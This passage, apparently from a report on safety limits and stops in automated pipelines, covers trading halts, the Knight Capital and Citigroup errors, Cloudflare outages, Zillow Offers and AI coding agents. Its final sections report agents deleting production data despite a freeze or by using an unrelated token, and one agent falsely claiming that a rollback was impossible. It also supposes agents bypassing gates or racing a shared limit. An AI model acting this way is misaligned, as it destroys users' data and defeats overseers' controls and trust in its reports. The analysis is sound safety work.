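China's experience is the most famous example of a trading halt going wrong, but it covers only two days in a falling market. Nobody knows how far prices would have dropped on those days without the rule. The authorities quickly withdrew the rule, which shows that they judged it a failure, but their judgment is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar days.

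The American halts had tripped only once, in 1997, before the market fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 7 percent halt then tripped four times between 9 and 18 March 2020. In a New York Stock Exchange report defending circuit breakers, Nicholas Brady and Robert Glauber wrote that prices stayed near the 7 percent level for most of the day after the halt on three of those days. On 16 March, prices later fell almost twice as far. Brady had led the commission that proposed circuit breakers after the 1987 crash.

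People have interpreted these four days differently. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy concluded that the halts had slowed the decline, but that the magnet effect had also occurred, because prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. Chen found no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning before the halts, and thinks it would probably have been fine without them. When prices level off after a halt, the pause may have helped, or the fall may already have been over.

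### Comparing pauses with similar moments

Pauses in single stocks happen much more often, so researchers can compare them with similar moments when trading continued. Comparing volatility before and after a halt is not enough when the halt was called for company news, because the news would have made prices volatile anyway. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *Nasdaq trading halts*, found that volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level after such halts when trading reopened following a five-minute period for quotes.

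Hautsch and Horvath tried to separate the two effects. They matched 195 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014 with 1,755 price moves from January 2009 to May 2010, before the rule existed. Each matched move was in the same stock and direction and exceeded 5 percent in five minutes. For both groups, they measured how conditions changed over the two hours around the event. They subtracted the older group's change from the newer group's and treated the difference as the effect of the pause.

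By this measure, pauses made markets less calm. Volatility was already higher than in the comparison group in the half hour before a pause, and it was about twice as high in the half hour after. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices and so a cost of trading, was about 10 percent wider some 45 minutes before the pause and about 20 percent wider in the hour after it. But pauses also had benefits. Traders placed more orders against the direction of the price move, and most orders placed during a pause were still there when trading resumed. The journal version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019), also concludes that pauses help traders find a price but cause extra volatility.

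Hautsch and Horvath attribute the disturbance before the pause to the magnet effect, but this explanation is doubtful for the earliest part. The limit for a single stock depends on the last five minutes of prices, so traders could hardly have predicted a pause 45 minutes ahead. The paused stocks may have been more volatile from the start of the day. Some of the comparison events may also have been milder, because the first version of the rule paused a stock only after a 10 percent move, while a move of just over 5 percent was enough for the comparison group.

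Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021 and reached the opposite conclusion about volatility. Most pauses there happen at nine in the morning, when the exchange matches the orders that have built up overnight. If the resulting price is too far from the last one, the stock does not open. The exchange keeps accepting orders and widens the permitted range every three minutes until the price falls within it.

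The permitted range is a fixed number of yen, so Kasahara and Yamada could compare shares that paused with similar shares that did not. For example, a 30-yen range is 3 percent of a 1,000-yen share but only 2.1 percent of a 1,400-yen share. If overnight news moves both by 2.5 percent, the first opens normally and the second pauses. Whether a share costs 1,000 or 1,400 yen has little to do with how volatile it will be that morning, so a later difference across many such shares is probably due to the pause. Kasahara and Yamada also allowed for differences between companies and between days.

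They estimate that a pause cut volatility over the next 30 minutes by about 31 percent and narrowed the bid-ask spread. Without the comparison based on yen, the same data misleadingly showed higher volatility after pauses, because large news had caused both the pauses and the volatility. The benefit was smaller in falling markets and for stocks that had been very volatile the day before, which is when a regulator would most want the pause to work.

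The order records show how the pauses helped. On 13 March 2020, Toyota's shares would have opened at 5,850 yen, down from 6,309 the day before. The exchange delayed the opening, new orders arrived, and the shares opened nine minutes later at 5,926 yen. Buyers reversed about a sixth of the fall. Across all the pauses, the average reversal was about 14 percent.

The American and Japanese results contradict each other less than they seem to. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had pauses with one that did not, so their estimate includes anything traders did because they expected a pause. Kasahara and Yamada compared stocks that were all subject to the same rule, so any nervousness the rule creates would affect both groups and largely cancel out. They found no magnet effect, but traders could not have rushed to trade before a pause at the opening auction, because no trading comes before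 it. The Tokyo pauses also followed much smaller price moves, in larger companies. A pause can therefore calm a market even if expecting the pause unsettles traders.

### When a pipeline resembles a pump

The retailer's unit error is like a nurse's misplaced decimal point in that the limit does not change how often it occurs. The forecasting model is as likely to count packets instead of cases with a bound of 3,000 as with a bound of 30,000. The retailer has to weigh false stops against missed errors when choosing the bound, but a tighter bound will not cause more faults.

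Nurses got around the pumps' limits because they wanted to treat a patient quickly or needed a fluid that was not in the drug library, not because they wanted to defeat the limits. Similarly, if a gate blocks an order from an AI agent told to keep the shelves full, the agent might place the order through a supplier's website that the gate does not cover.

The retailer can look for this by comparing suppliers' invoices with the gate's log. If a third of the spending never passed through the gate, as a third of the infusions in Bogotá ran outside the library, a low number of wrong orders in the log means little. Each bypass is also a clue to a missing feature. For example, if a product isn't on the gate's list, staff will keep ordering it some other way until it is added.

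### When a pipeline resembles a market

A magnet effect requires participants who can tell that a limit is near, would lose something if it tripped, and can act before it does. Several agents that share a budget may meet all three conditions, while a single forecasting model meets none of them.

Suppose the retailer has 20 shops, each with its own ordering agent, and all of them share the $2 million limit on unpaid orders. On Thursday, unpaid orders stand at $1.8 million, and the shops need another $100,000 of goods that week, which would bring the total to $1.9 million. But the agents can see the total, and each one sends next week's $20,000 order early to make sure it gets through. The early orders would add $400,000. The gate stops all orders once the total reaches $2 million, so some of this week's orders are blocked because next week's went through first.

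Tightening the limit would make this worse, because the agents would be close to it more often. Separate quotas for each shop would remove the reason to hurry. The gate could also release orders by when the shop needs the goods instead of when the order arrives, so ordering early would give a shop no advantage.

Hiding the total might help as well, but in Heng's experiment, agents that could see a running count of their commands used far fewer of them. Those agents worked together on one task, so none of them gained by using up the allowance first. Agents acting for different shops might respond to such a count by speeding up.

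The trading studies cannot show how likely this is. Traders have their own money or jobs at stake, while an ordering agent will rush only if its instructions or training favour getting its own orders through. Developers could create that tendency unintentionally if they reward an agent for completed orders while a shared limit is in force, since the agent may learn to order before the others do. They could test for this by running several agents under a shared limit, once with the remaining allowance visible and once with it hidden, to see whether the agents order earlier when they can see the allowance.

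The Tokyo results also suggest how to use the time during a stop. The exchange blocks trades but keeps accepting orders, and it opens the stock as soon as the price is within the range. The retailer's gate could likewise hold the purchase order while accepting a corrected forecast, a stock count from the warehouse or a note from the buyer. Without new information, a wrong order would still be wrong after a 15-minute stop. If an update brings the order within its limits, the gate can release it at once.

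## Case reports from trading firms: Knight Capital and Citigroup

Exchange halts act on a whole market, but a trading error usually starts inside one firm, where an order passes through several programs before it reaches an exchange. After an error does serious damage, regulators sometimes publish a minute-by-minute account of it that shows which limits acted. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital had no working stop after its last program. In 2022, Citigroup had blocks, warnings and alerts at several stages, so its case shows how different controls handled the same error.

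### The server that Knight missed

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, old code inside SMARS that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full, so the count was in effect a hard stop. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. This left Power Peg able to run without the hard stop.

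In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of SMARS's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed that one server lacked the new code.

The scheme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled its orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were full. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the parent orders were full but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares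 it did not have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The loss took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The fault also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Knight's technicians tried to find the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses even if no one knew what was wrong with it.

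### Messages and limits that could not stop an order

Knight's systems had produced evidence of the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, SMARS processed some other orders meant for early trading, and an internal program emailed a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". They received 97 such emails before 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

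The SEC believes that Knight could have prevented the losses by including these emails in its monitoring. Anyone reading them would still have had to work out why a function abandoned nine years earlier was causing errors, but would have had up to 89 minutes to do it.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that collected positions from several sources, including trades Knight could not match to a customer's order. Because of this mix, staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring program showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already.

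The 212 parent orders were correct when they passed Knight's controls at earlier handoffs. The error arose inside SMARS, after the last check on quantity. SMARS had a price limit that kept an order within 9.5 percent of the best market price when the order arrived. That limit did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included all 212. A limit on the size of each child order wouldn't have helped either, since the average trade was for about 100 shares.

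### Which stop would have acted, and when

The SEC's account allows rough estimates of when different stops would have acted.

| Possible stop | Handoff | When it would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new code off until all eight servers match | From installation to live use | Before 1 August |
| Keep SMARS closed until someone explains the emailed error | From early trading to the main session | From 8:01, 89 minutes before the open |
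| Block child orders beyond the size of the parent order | From SMARS to the exchanges | At the first excess order |
| Block new orders once the account exceeds $2 million | From SMARS to the exchanges | After about one second at the average pace |

The last estimate comes from dividing the unwanted positions, $6.65 billion in total, by 45 minutes, which gives an average growth of about $2.5 million a second. Even if trading had started a hundred times more slowly, the account would have passed $2 million within a minute and a half. If losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000 at that point.

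The real figure would have been somewhat higher, because orders already on their way to an exchange can still trade after a limit is triggered. Knight's position limits did not count such orders. Linking this account to order entry might also have caused false stops, because the account held positions from other sources. The SEC does not report how close the account usually came to $2 million.

Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have been more precise. This check doesn't require anyone to estimate a tolerable loss, because the customer's order already sets the correct maximum. It would also have let the seven healthy servers keep running. An AI agent that splits one request into many tool calls needs the same comparison. If a customer is owed a $50 refund and the agent issues 40 refunds of $50, each refund is within a limit of $50 per call, and only a comparison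 with the original request shows the error.

Knight already used a hard stop in one trading group, where certain strategies shut down automatically if they exceeded their loss limits. In October 2011, ten months before the SMARS failure, another trading desk accidentally left test data in use after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when trading opened on Monday. Knight changed that desk's system so that it would stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not look for similar gaps in other systems.

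### Citigroup's basket, stage by stage

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The tool the trader could have used to work out the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into the order system, which accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million in the field for units. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

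The error resembles the retailer's confusion of packets with cases. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains why the trader did not see it. To confirm the size, the trader looked at a field that multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system had replaced the missing price with −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

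A badly chosen fallback replaced missing data with a price of −1, which made the basket look right. A share index cannot have that price, so a simple range check could have blocked the order at this point.

The order system then checked the basket and passed it to CitiSmart, Citigroup's electronic trading system, where an algorithm divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day.

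| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

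The sale of $1.4 billion took about 14 minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

Part of this containment was luck. CitiSmart rejected the seven orders because data were missing and some markets were closed for the holiday, not because the orders were too large. The algorithm's slow pace also helped. It was designed to spread trades over the day, so it sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion in those 14 minutes. That pace acted as a rate limit, but the algorithm had no total at which it would stop.

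Blocks and suspensions together held back about 94 percent of the basket's value, but the remaining $24.6 billion was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell, and the algorithm could have gone on selling it. When an error is very large, the amount that gets through is a better measure of a gate than the share it blocks.

### Warnings and blocks on the same basket

Before the basket left the order system, a window appeared with 711 warnings. Of these, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks.

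| Control | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 65 warnings in the order system | Hard stop | The system cancelled 58 orders |
| 646 warnings in the same window | Soft stop | The trader overrode them all |
| Confirmation window showing the remaining total | Soft stop | The trader clicked "OK" |
| 284 notices of orders above $25 million | Alert | Monitoring staff did not escalate them |
| Suspensions in CitiSmart | Hard stop | 242 orders stopped trading |
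| 234 notices of suspensions | Alert | A filter hid 226 of them from a second team |

The window showed 18 lines at a time, so reading the full list would have taken 40 screens. The trader could override the soft warnings without scrolling, and did. The warning about the basket's total value, the figure that mattered, was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because of the missing market data.

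The trader also approved the next confirmation window, which correctly gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, so poor design does not explain everything. Habit may have played a part. In November 2020, another order from the same desk had triggered a pop-up about a price limit. The trader who closed it said that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Auditors had also found in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks in the order system were appropriate.

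The trader dismissed all 646 warnings with one decision, so they should not be counted as 646 failures. The soft limits covered more of the basket than the hard limits, because an order triggered a soft warning at $50 million but a hard block only at $2 billion. If the trader had chosen "Cancel all", the soft stop would have prevented the whole incident, while Citigroup's hard limits were too loose and let $196 billion continue.

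At 8:48, eight minutes before the basket went through, the desk that usually monitored internal orders handed over to another desk because of planned leave. The replacement desk normally monitored orders from outside clients. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, which the monitoring system linked to one desk and one trader. As the market fell, the monitoring staff telephoned Citigroup's trading desks and searched news services for the cause. They did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

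A second monitoring team saw only eight of the 234 suspension notices because its software filtered out the rest. The team emailed the replacement desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later. CitiSmart's suspensions took effect whether or not anyone read these messages. But the monitoring desks could release suspended orders, so they could have restarted the sale by mistake.

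The trader found the error partly by chance. At 9:07, the trader opened a screen of the desk's positions to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

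The trader ended the sale with the help of a screen that neither blocked anything nor sent an alert. Unlike the monitoring desks, the trader knew roughly what the position should be. A program that received the expected position along with the order could compare it with the actual position without waiting for someone to open the screen.

### Limits per stock and limits per basket

The hard block in the order system stopped any order above $2 billion in a single stock, but a basket can contain hundreds of orders just below that limit. Citigroup lowered the limit to $250 million three days after the incident and added a limit on the whole basket eight days later. Without the basket limit, a basket of 349 stocks could total up to $698 billion under the original limit and about $87 billion under the lower one.

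| Hard limit | Largest permitted basket | Multiple of the intended $58 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion per stock | $698 billion | About 12,000 |
| $250 million per stock | About $87 billion | About 1,500 |
| $4 billion per basket | $4 billion | About 69 |

The mistaken basket was therefore smaller than the per-stock limit could have allowed. Hard blocks still caught more than half its value because its orders in some companies were much larger than in others. A lower limit would have caught more orders, but no realistic per-stock limit controls the total when the number of stocks can vary.

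Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft limit of $100 million. According to the FCA, a hard block on the basket would have cancelled every order before any reached CitiSmart. This is one of the regulators' safest conclusions, since the $444 billion basket exceeded any plausible limit.

The $4 billion limit is well suited to this mistake. Typing a dollar value in the units field multiplies the basket by about 7,684, so the limit would block the order for any intended basket above roughly $520,000. It would not catch an extra zero that turned $58 million into $580 million. The soft limit would flag that basket, but the trader could override the warning.

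A limit set for each stock could also have stopped the incident. Citigroup had a hard block on orders above 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Orders sent to the algorithms had a soft limit at 30 percent. The FCA found that the 95 percent block would have cancelled every order in the basket. Two billion dollars may be a few hours' trading in one company and many weeks' trading in another, so a limit based on each stock's volume suits each company better, just as the retailer sets each product's bound from its own demand. A limit on the total is still needed alongside the limits for each stock.

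### Blocking part of a linked order

Blocking only the biggest orders in a large, correct basket would also cause a problem, because the remaining orders would no longer offset the client's trade. In this case, the 58 blocked orders averaged about $4.3 billion, while the 291 that passed averaged less than $0.7 billion.

The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an incident at the same firm in May 2018 that shows how this can cause a loss. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares of one company from a competitor to Citigroup, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Monitoring staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares in time for the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until after the auction.

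The purchase pushed up the closing price because there was no sale to balance it. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's hard stop had worked correctly on each order, and the loss came from how staff resubmitted them. Their monitoring system did not show that the orders belonged together, and it listed notices in sequence instead of by size or urgency.

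A gate should therefore hold or release linked outputs together. If the retailer orders Christmas trees from a grower and trucks from a haulage firm, blocking only the trucks leaves the trees in the field. Similarly, if an AI agent moves money by taking it from one account and then adding it to another, a stop between the two steps can leave the money in neither account.

### Controls that had stopped working

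One CitiSmart control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup set this limit at 5 percent, then raised it to 15 percent in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the May 2022 incident. During the incident, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that a 5 percent limit would have made the mistaken sale significantly smaller. It could not have prevented the sale entirely, because this kind of limit takes effect only after the price has moved.

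Citigroup traders also changed limits without the required approval from a risk committee. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 such changes to the maximum trade value in another system, which quoted prices to clients. Only 31 were increases. The traders did not know that the policy required approval, and the software accepted their changes without it.

In January 2021, Citigroup decided to switch off some checks in the program that sends orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart already ran the same checks at an earlier stage. A software bug also switched off the program's controls on duplicate orders, volume and price. The disabled controls sent no alerts, so nobody noticed for four months. In May, one client's order began to generate about 600 child orders a second. The exchange spotted the problem, and by the time Citigroup's technicians cancelled the order, the program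 had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

Knight had made a very similar mistake when it changed a program without noticing that the program had lost the step that prevented repeated orders. A test that sends a duplicate order would have found either fault. The test has to run after every change, because a gate that never trips may be broken.

Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority criticised it for never testing how an order flowed from entry to execution. The suspensions might have passed a test of CitiSmart alone, because they did suspend orders. Sending an oversized basket through a test copy of the whole chain would have shown that hundreds of orders still reached the algorithm. Knight's review had a related gap, in that its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS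 itself malfunctioned.

To test the whole pipeline, the retailer would replace cases with packets in the forecasting model's data, then check what the purchasing program tried to send. Testing the whole pipeline matters more when it is made up of AI agents, because one agent may reword or split an output before it reaches the next gate, so a check that works on sample inputs may fail on what the previous agent writes.

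### What enforcement cases can establish

These cases are unusually detailed because regulators can demand internal records that outsiders never see. Their findings establish the order of events, which controls acted, and how long people took to respond. Neither firm contested the findings in a hearing. Knight paid the SEC (2013) $12 million without admitting or denying its findings, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's (2024).

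The regulators' claims about what could have happened vary in strength. A $4 billion limit would clearly block a $444 billion basket. It is much harder to know whether a Knight employee who read one of the emails would have understood it, or how quickly Citigroup's monitoring desk could have reached the trader. The FCA is suitably careful about the alerts, writing only that escalating them "may have led" to an earlier cancellation.

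These cases can't show how often hard stops work. If a New York trader had made the same typing mistake and the basket block had cancelled it, there would have been no market fall and probably no public investigation. The notices also don't report how often that block held up correct baskets in its nine years of use. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always identify a limit that would have prevented it, but they rarely have to count the false stops the limit would have caused on other days.

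Supervisors' reviews of ordinary firms are a partial remedy. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, though at some it was unclear who was responsible for those controls. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with inadequate controls at about a quarter of all such firms.

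The EU review was less reassuring. After the May 2022 crash, ESMA and national regulators asked firms how they set their limits and used hard and soft blocks. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). Neither review published the number of orders that firms blocked or the share of those that were actual errors, and both figures are needed to estimate how often the stops succeed.

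## Case reports from machine-learning services and AI agents

When a software service fails, the company that runs it usually writes the public account, sometimes on the same day. Its engineers have the logs and the code, so these accounts are good evidence of which limit was triggered and when. But the company decides what to leave out and wants customers to believe it has fixed the fault. Accounts from customers and outside observers provide a partial check in some of the cases below.

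### Cloudflare's limit of 200 features

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. A machine-learning model gives requests a bot score, which estimates whether a program or a person sent them, and customers can block visitors by score. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written that day by the company's chief executive, describes how this pipeline failed. Every five minutes, a database query lists the request traits, called features, that the model uses. Cloudflare sends the list as a file to every machine in its network, where the proxy, the program that routes traffic, loads it.

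At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The new file exceeded the proxy's limit of 200 features, although the model used only about 60. The limit existed because the proxy reserved memory in advance to run faster. It correctly rejected the faulty file, though nobody had set it for that purpose.

In the newer version of the proxy, the code that checked the limit rejected the file but had no instructions for what to do next, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The proxy could have kept using the last good file, but the handoff had only a hard stop and no fallback.

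The limit was also a weak test for this fault. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, which is within the limit, so the file must have held more rows than those figures suggest. A check for repeated names would have caught even one duplicate.

An automated test detected the errors at 11:31, three minutes after they reached customers, but most traffic did not recover until 14:30. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, went down by coincidence. The crash message that Prince reproduces refers to neither the file nor the limit. A message such as "feature file over 200" might have saved hours. Engineers eventually stopped the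 production of new files and put an earlier one in place by hand, because the system had no fallback that did this automatically.

### Crashing compared with carrying on

Cloudflare was still moving customers off an older proxy, which handled the same file differently. The older proxy stayed up but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing, while those with rules against bots turned away many real visitors.

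The older proxy did less immediate harm. At 13:05, Cloudflare engineers moved two internal services to it as a remedy, and errors fell. But the harm from a wrong score depends on whether the score is too low or too high. A score of zero made the rules block people. If the fault had instead marked everyone as human, bots would have got through and no site owner would have received a complaint.

A silent fault can also last longer than a crash. Suppose a crash costs an online shop $10,000 a minute and wrong scores cost it $1,000 a minute. A three-hour crash would cost $1.8 million, and wrong scores would cost more than that only if they lasted over 30 hours. People notice error pages across the internet within minutes, but a shop might take a week to work out why its sales have fallen, which would cost it about $10 million.

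Keeping the last good file would have prevented most of both losses. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identifies two handoffs where a sensible default would probably have kept any customer from being affected. The proxy could have used validated default settings when it could not read the file, and it could have let traffic through when the bot module failed.

Cloudflare finished this work in the spring, according to its *Code Orange* (2026). Its services now use the last good configuration where they can. Otherwise, each service lets traffic through or blocks it, whichever does less harm. The bot module lets it through. Most configuration changes now roll out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects problems. Engineers must also write services that check their inputs before using them.

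Gradual release delays this file, which Prince says must spread quickly because attackers change tactics quickly. Cloudflare estimates that the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible for a crash, but detecting the older proxy's scores of zero would require monitoring the scores themselves, because they would not show up in a count of error pages.

Cloudflare's posts give different lengths for the outage. Prince's timeline runs from 11:28 to 14:30, about three hours, but the December plan gives about two hours and ten minutes. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30, which supports the timeline's start time but does not explain the difference.

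### When the stop causes the outage

Prince's list of repairs included more kill switches, which turn off a feature immediately. On 5 December, 17 days after the first outage, a kill switch caused another outage. Engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, and they switched off an internal testing tool because it did not support the larger buffer (Cloudflare, 2025).

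The kill switch correctly made the proxy skip the tool's rule, but the next piece of code needed a result from that rule and failed without one. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The engineers had followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules. The bug had been in the code for years.

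Cloudflare was rolling out the larger buffer gradually, while the kill switch reached every server within seconds. An emergency control has to work fast, so Cloudflare could not simply slow the switch down, but it could have first tried it on every type of rule in a test copy of the proxy. The retailer should likewise block each kind of output once in a test and confirm that the next program can run without it.

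Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still favours kill switches, because every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and operators then need to be able to change it while it runs. Cloudflare had used the kill switch involved in this outage to limit earlier incidents "on a number of occasions", but its report gives no count. Readers therefore can't tell whether the record is closer to one outage in ten uses, which would be poor, or one in a thousand, which might be good. Outsiders rarely hear about the stops that worked, as with the trading firms.

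A stop can also lock out the people who need to release it. During both outages, Cloudflare's security systems delayed engineers trying to reach their tools. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot check, which had also failed. The company has since built backup access for 18 services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

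Once the good file was in place in November, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour. A gate that has held up hundreds of orders should therefore release only a few at first, as a half-open circuit breaker does.

### Zillow Offers and errors that take months to appear

Cloudflare's proxy could count the features in a file immediately, but at the American property company Zillow, nobody could measure an error in one handoff for months. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, so the price it could afford to pay depended on a forecast of the resale price. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business because house prices had proved far less predictable than it had expected (Zillow, 2021).

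Zillow's home-buying business lost about $304 million in the third quarter, when it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). That is about $31,000 per home bought, though some of the loss may come from homes bought in earlier quarters. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (National Mortgage Professional, 2021) reported that Zillow hoped to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. An error of $31,000 is about 8 percent of that price, which is too small for an output bound on single purchases to catch.

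A limit on forecast error would catch such a fault, but late. Zillow had found it too hard to forecast prices as much as six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. At Zillow's third-quarter pace of about 745 purchases a week, a company that takes six months to resell a home would buy over 19,000 homes before the first sale revealed a new fault. The earliest sales might also look too good, because homes often sell fast when the asking price is too low.

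The company could revalue its unsold homes every week from recent sales nearby. This would give an earlier warning, but if the revaluation uses the same forecasting model, it may repeat the model's mistake.

An exposure limit can work without resale prices. Zillow's stock of homes grew by 6,648 in the quarter, or about 511 a week. At that rate, a hypothetical hard stop that let the stock grow by at most 2,000 would have tripped after about four weeks, and the company could then have bought a home only when it sold one.

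| | Actual quarter | With the hypothetical cap |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 9,680 | 5,032 |
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 3,032 |
| Growth in stock | 6,648 | 2,000 |
| Loss, if proportional to homes bought | $304 million | about $158 million |

The last row is only a rough guide, because homes bought early in the quarter may have lost more or less than later ones. The cap would not have improved the forecasts. If prices had risen as expected, it would have blocked thousands of profitable purchases. The cap would also need to count homes under contract.

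Zillow's management decided to stop buying homes, and it is unclear whether any automatic limit existed. In October, the company said it would sign no new purchase contracts that year, citing a backlog of renovations. About two weeks later, it closed the business, citing problems with its forecasts. Its shareholder letter also mentioned COVID-19 and an imbalance between supply and demand, according to The Truth About Mortgage's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can't Forecast Future Home Prices*. The backlog and the forecasting problem are compatible explanations, since a company that buys three homes for every one it sells will probably also run short of builders. But investors who relied on the October statement would not have known about the forecasting problem. Zillow's fallback was to sell the remaining homes over several quarters and cut 25% of its staff.

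### A freeze that was only an instruction

On 18 July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, posted that a Replit coding agent he was testing had deleted his entire production database, which holds an application's live data. He said this happened during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. LatestLY reproduces his posts and a reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

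The handoff occurred when the agent sent its command to the database. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but its database account still had permission to make them, and the database accepted the command. An enforced freeze would have removed that permission until Lemkin restored it.

Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so the agent could no longer reach live data while building an application. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change live code. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad promised that a freeze would now hold. The later handoff to production still needs protection, because when a developer publishes the finished application, any changes to the structure of its database must reach production too, and a mistake in those changes could delete live data.

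The fallback was a rollback, which returns the database to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version, so a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. A user who believed the agent would have given up on data that still existed. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking" may also be unreliable, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for an action whether or not that reason caused it.

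### One deletion command with two routes

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how, nine months later, another coding agent deleted data at PocketOS, a company he founded that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane says this took nine seconds and removed the live data along with its backups.

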